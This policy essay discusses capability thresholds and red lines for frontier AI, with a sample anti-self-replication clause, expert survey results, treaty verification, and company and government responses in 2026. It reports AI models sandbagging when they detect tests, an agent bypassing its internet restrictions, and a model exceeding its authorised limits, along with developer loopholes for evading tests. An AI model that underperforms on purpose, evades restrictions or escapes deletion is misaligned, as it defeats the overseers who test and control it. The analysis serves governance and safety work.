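A stand-in is necessary partly because testing the capability itself may be dangerous. For example, nobody should test whether a system can survive on the open internet by letting it try. Inspectors can test for a weaker capability on a sealed network, and the rule can require developers to stop well before a system reaches the dangerous one.

*Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, calls such an early limit a "yellow line". The paper plots capability against safety and proposes that both should advance at the same rate, along a 45-degree line. Red lines lie where capability far exceeds safety, and the yellow line comes before that region. A model below the yellow line would need only basic tests, while the developer of a model above it would have to provide stronger assurance.

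The scheme is hard to apply because nobody has a unit for safety, let alone one comparable with a unit for capability. It would also let a developer move back below the yellow warning line by claiming that its safeguards had improved. A drafter who wants developers to abstain can avoid both problems by defining the yellow and red lines on a single scale of capability.

The gap between the warning line and the red line has to allow for how fast the capability grows, how long people take to react, and how much the tests miss. Suppose the red line is a system whose copies can keep running for 30 days while people try to delete them, and this survival time doubles every four months. If inspectors test every three months and need another month to act, survival time can double before anyone stops the work. If the tests also measure only half of the true survival time, the warning line has to be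 at a quarter of 30 days, or about a week. If survival time doubled every two months, the warning line would have to be below four days.

### A sample clause and how to evade it

The following clause uses those figures, and all its numbers are invented.

1. Nobody may train, run or release an AI system whose copies could keep running for 30 days while people tried to delete them.
2. The regulator shall appoint a tester for every model whose training uses more than 10^26 operations. The tester shall run 20 trials on a sealed network every three months during training, and again before anyone uses the model. Each trial ends after seven days.
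3. If any copy is still running at the end of any trial, the developer shall stop training and using the model that day, lock away its files and inform the regulator within 24 hours.
4. Work may resume only if the developer shows, in answer to an opposing team of experts, that the model's copies could not last 30 days.
5. The regulator shall review these figures every year and may tighten them at once. It may relax them, or remove the entry, only after publishing its evidence and hearing objections for six months. No relaxation applies to a model already in training.

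Because each trial ends after a week, the testers never use the forbidden ability in full. They still depend on the seal, and after the failures of 2026 they have little reason to trust it completely.

The easiest way to evade the clause is to stay below 10^26 operations. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given level of capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. On those estimates, a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 operations this year would take between 1.7 × 10^24 and 3.3 × 10^25 next year, and would go untested. The regulator would have to keep lowering the threshold, which would subject more and more harmless models to testing.

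A developer could also exploit the trials by making small changes to a system and resubmitting it. A system that survives the week in one attempt out of ten has a 12 per cent chance of not surviving any of its 20 attempts (0.9^20), and so of passing the test. If the developer can submit five versions, the chance that at least one passes is 48 per cent. The regulator could prevent this by counting the results of earlier versions against later ones.

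A developer could also submit the model without the software tools that customers will give it, or the model might perform below its ability because it detects the test. Testers can add the tools themselves, but they have no reliable remedy for deliberate underperformance. After a failed trial, the developer might abandon the model and build another from a copy saved the week before. The clause should therefore cover every model that descends from the one that failed.

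The last paragraph of the clause makes it easier to tighten the rule than to relax it, on the view that a missed danger does more harm than a delay. Critics could cite the false alarm over GPT-2 to argue that this would keep a mistaken entry in force for too long. An expiry date would force the regulator to justify the entry again every few years, but opponents could then defeat a sound entry by delaying the decision.

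### Computing power, capability, risk or prohibition

The sample clause uses computing power to decide which models need testing, and capability to decide which must stop. A drafter could instead define the limit in terms of risk, or prohibit a capability regardless of safeguards. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked experts about all four approaches. They invited 379 people, mostly from the OECD's network of AI experts, and 166 took part in September and October 2024. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), though not everyone answered every question.

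The survey defined a capability threshold as a combination of what a model can do and which safeguards would be adequate. It defined a red line as a capability unacceptable regardless of safeguards, which is close to full abstention. The table's last column gives the average agreement that each kind of limit should exist.

| Limit written in | What an inspector checks | Earliest useful check | Main weakness | Agreement |
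|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Operations used in training | Before training | A poor guide to danger that soon goes out of date | 0.28 |
| Capability | Test results and safeguards | During training | Tests miss abilities, and nobody is sure which safeguards are adequate | 1.13 |
| Risk | Estimated probability and severity of harm | Whenever analysts can model the harm | Estimates are unreliable and companies may understate them | 1.07 |
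| Outright prohibition | Test results alone | During training | Better safeguards earn the developer nothing | 1.01 |

The last three scores are too close to rank, but computing power clearly had less support. Participants agreed (1.20) that computing power alone should not determine whether a system poses an unacceptable risk. They agreed more mildly (0.68) that it could be used to select systems for closer examination, as in the sample clause. The EU's AI Act already uses a threshold of 10^25 operations in roughly this way. People from the private sector tended to disagree even with that use (−0.17), while everyone else tended to agree (0.79).

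Participants strongly supported halting development after a company crosses a red line (1.27). They gave somewhat less support to a halt when a company exceeds a capability threshold without adequate safeguards (0.83). They were evenly balanced on a strict rule barring deployment whenever estimated risk exceeds a threshold (0.00), mainly because the estimates are so unreliable.

The experts strongly favoured checking systems before deployment (1.46), were less keen on checks during training (0.83) and were close to neutral about checks before training (0.46). This is awkward for a rule against creating a capability, which depends most on checks before training.

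They rejected letting companies set the thresholds alone (−1.43) and mildly opposed letting governments do so alone (−0.42). They preferred panels that also include academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08), with accredited third parties verifying the results (1.28). Conflicts of interest worried them more than almost anything else in the survey.

Schuett and colleagues did not ask whether thresholds were a good idea, and they acknowledge that this may have made thresholds look desirable. The answers also predate the incidents and pauses of 2026.

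### Checking that nobody is doing the research

A national regulator can send testers into a company that has registered its models, but an international rule also has to deal with undeclared projects. In 2025 Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty to prevent the premature creation of superintelligent AI. As Barnett, also at the institute, describes it, governments would ban training runs above a fixed amount of computing power, move every sizeable cluster of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, and restrict research that would let developers do more with less computing power. Other countries could inspect all of this. People could keep using existing models.

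Barnett allows that last exemption because he assumes that existing models are not catastrophically dangerous, and he counts models that could substantially help to build dangerous successors as catastrophically dangerous. By the end of 2026 this assumption was doubtful, since METR attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. If the assumption is wrong, inspectors must monitor how people run models as well as how they train them. That is a much bigger task, because training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips while running it takes only a few.

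Research is harder to monitor than training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible methods, from tip-offs to automatic inspection of computer code, but does not decide which research a treaty should forbid. Scher cites a finding that about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, were developed with less computing power than eight high-end chips provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

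Many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large model, so researchers need a large cluster to find out which ones work at scale. Inspectors could therefore review the code for training runs on monitored clusters and look for undisclosed methods. A hidden laboratory might still invent a better method, but it would have trouble using it at full scale without exposing itself.

To find covert projects, Scher would rely mostly on whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. The American financial regulator gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. For companies that have declared themselves, he favours automated review of their code and of what people ask AI systems to do. Human inspectors would step in only when something looked wrong. Companies could also register research plans in advance. A company determined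 to cheat would ignore this requirement, but it could no longer claim that a violation was an honest mistake.

Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem and expects AI to make it worse. A covert project now needs experts from a pool of perhaps tens of thousands worldwide, and people might notice if some of them disappeared into a secret programme. Once AI systems can do the research, the project will need only chips. Scher also acknowledges that some of the methods need years of development, and that governments could misuse others to spy on critics or suppress legitimate science. He guesses that criminal penalties would reduce work on frontier AI to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level, but calls the figure speculative.

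Arms control precedents are only partly reassuring. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust, but missiles are much easier to find than a few racks of chips. The chemical weapons treaty allows short-notice inspections of any site, but no country has ever requested one.

Nobody can currently verify that a developer has deleted a dangerous model. Training leaves copies on many machines, and the files of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. The sample clause therefore requires the developer to lock the files away, and inspectors would have to keep watching the company. This is a strong practical reason to stop a capability before anyone creates it, because a country can show with some confidence that it has not run an enormous training programme but can't show that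 no copy of a finished model remains.

Barnett also concedes that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to recognise a point of no return before passing it. He concludes that governments should prepare early. A sceptic could reply that the same ignorance makes expensive controls hard to justify. This objection is weaker against his immediate proposals, such as tracking chips and requiring companies to report capabilities, because they would not halt anything and would be useful even if a government never imposed a ban.

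### What companies did with their own limits

No such treaty exists, so companies have mostly judged their own compliance. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. They promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that each company would set for itself.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) uses 65 criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, to grade the policies that 12 companies published after the summit. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere lowest with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so companies could do considerably better using practices that already exist.

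Promises to pause were often vague. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" a halt or would act "as appropriate". Meta clearly committed to stopping development if its safeguards failed, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a threat, so the promise could lapse if a competitor had an equally dangerous model. Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept. None promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

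Some limits also became looser. Google DeepMind once set a threshold for AI that substantially accelerated AI research ("e.g. 2x") compared with 2020–2024. A later version refers only to "historical rates" and gives no number. xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments. Stelling and colleagues allow that a company may have learned that its first wording was wrong, but when companies give no reasons, outsiders can't tell whether a change corrects a mistake or weakens a commitment. A rule can address this by requiring every change to be accompanied by the old text, the new text and the reasons for it.

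The grades measure companies' written policies rather than their conduct. A company with a thin policy may be careful in practice, and a company far from the frontier can make strict promises that it never expects to keep. The events of 2026 are a better test of conduct.

OpenAI's framework required the company to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as it announced on 18 August, and put its largest planned run of that type of training on hold. According to the company's *Path to Astra*, that run restarted on 28 August. OpenAI rated Astra as Critical on 1 September and began releasing it on 3 September. It limited Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

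OpenAI can argue that the clause worked as intended, since it required safeguards and the company provided them. The weakness is that OpenAI decided which safeguards were adequate while standing to profit from the release. The version of its framework that Stelling and colleagues graded described security in detail for the level below Critical but not for Critical itself, so it gave outsiders no detailed standard, set in advance, for checking the decision.

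OpenAI went further later in September. It paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models after an agent got round restrictions on its internet access, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The company said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved the October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Shelving a finished product is costly, so this is good evidence that a company can restrain itself. But the model already existed, and someone could still steal it.

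In February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, the company would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace. Defenders of flexible policies add that rigid commitments can distort how a company assesses risk, presumably because staff have a reason not to find a bad result if it would stop their work.

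Every company can use the argument about competitors at once, which weakens it. Stelling and colleagues report concerns that measuring risk against competitors could therefore let standards fall across the industry, but in their 2026 revision they credit Anthropic with explaining its change at length in public. Their grades appear to reflect the older policy, because they still count Anthropic's commitment to pause training.

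Anthropic kept pausing work after it dropped the pledge. In August it halted outside tests of hacking ability and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, and in November it announced the delay to its next model. Written promises were therefore a poor guide to behaviour at both companies. Most of the 2026 pauses followed an embarrassing incident and, if they ended, did so when the company itself was satisfied. Such voluntary restraint is useful when a failure is visible and limited, but it offers much less protection against a capability whose first failure would be irreversible.

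### Where governments stood in December 2026

The United States had chosen to let AI companies supervise themselves. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for each company, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. It addresses a gap, since seven of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues graded scored zero for internal audit. But an auditor can only check a company against some standard, and the accord's known terms don't limit what a company may build.

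The United States and China also agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). They do not even use the same name for the talks, which China calls an AI dialogue and the United States calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Still, exchanging information is one of the steps Barnett recommends before any treaty, because neither country will accept a lasting limit without a way to see what the other is doing.

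Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It opens with the benefits of AI, then warns of serious risks and mentions systems that had recently got round testing safeguards. Støre compared the proposed international institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Stubb prefers the same model but left the form open to avoid putting off governments that distrust the United Nations.

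InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) reports that the organisers deliberately did not ask for a pause or a slowdown. They hope the United States and China will eventually join, and a demand to stop would have made that less likely. The call is therefore compatible with red lines but does not endorse abstention. An institution that could verify thresholds would be as necessary for a ban as for supervised development, so advocates of abstention still have reason to support it.

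According to *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026), governments and leading companies pledged in Paris on 9 November to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. Tests and warnings would help enforce a red line only after someone had decided what result should stop the work.

National laws outside the two leading countries contain few such decisions. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* covers 19 countries and the European Union up to 30 July 2026 and counts 127 prohibitions in laws, drafts, guidance and strategies. Of these, 90 concern uses of AI, 24 capabilities and 13 outcomes. About half of the prohibitions on uses are legally binding, but only a fifth of those on capabilities are. None of the 127 prohibitions specifies a level of capability at which it takes effect.

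The strictest prohibitions are also the least closely monitored. Of 39 absolute bans, 27 name no way of detecting a violation. Many are in criminal laws or ethical charters, where the authorities wait for a complaint, which would be useless for a capability hidden inside a company. Eleven of the 20 jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI systems, but only the European Union's AI Office has the power to act on what it finds. Britain's testing institute, for example, could discover that a model had crossed a red line but would have no authority to make the developer stop.
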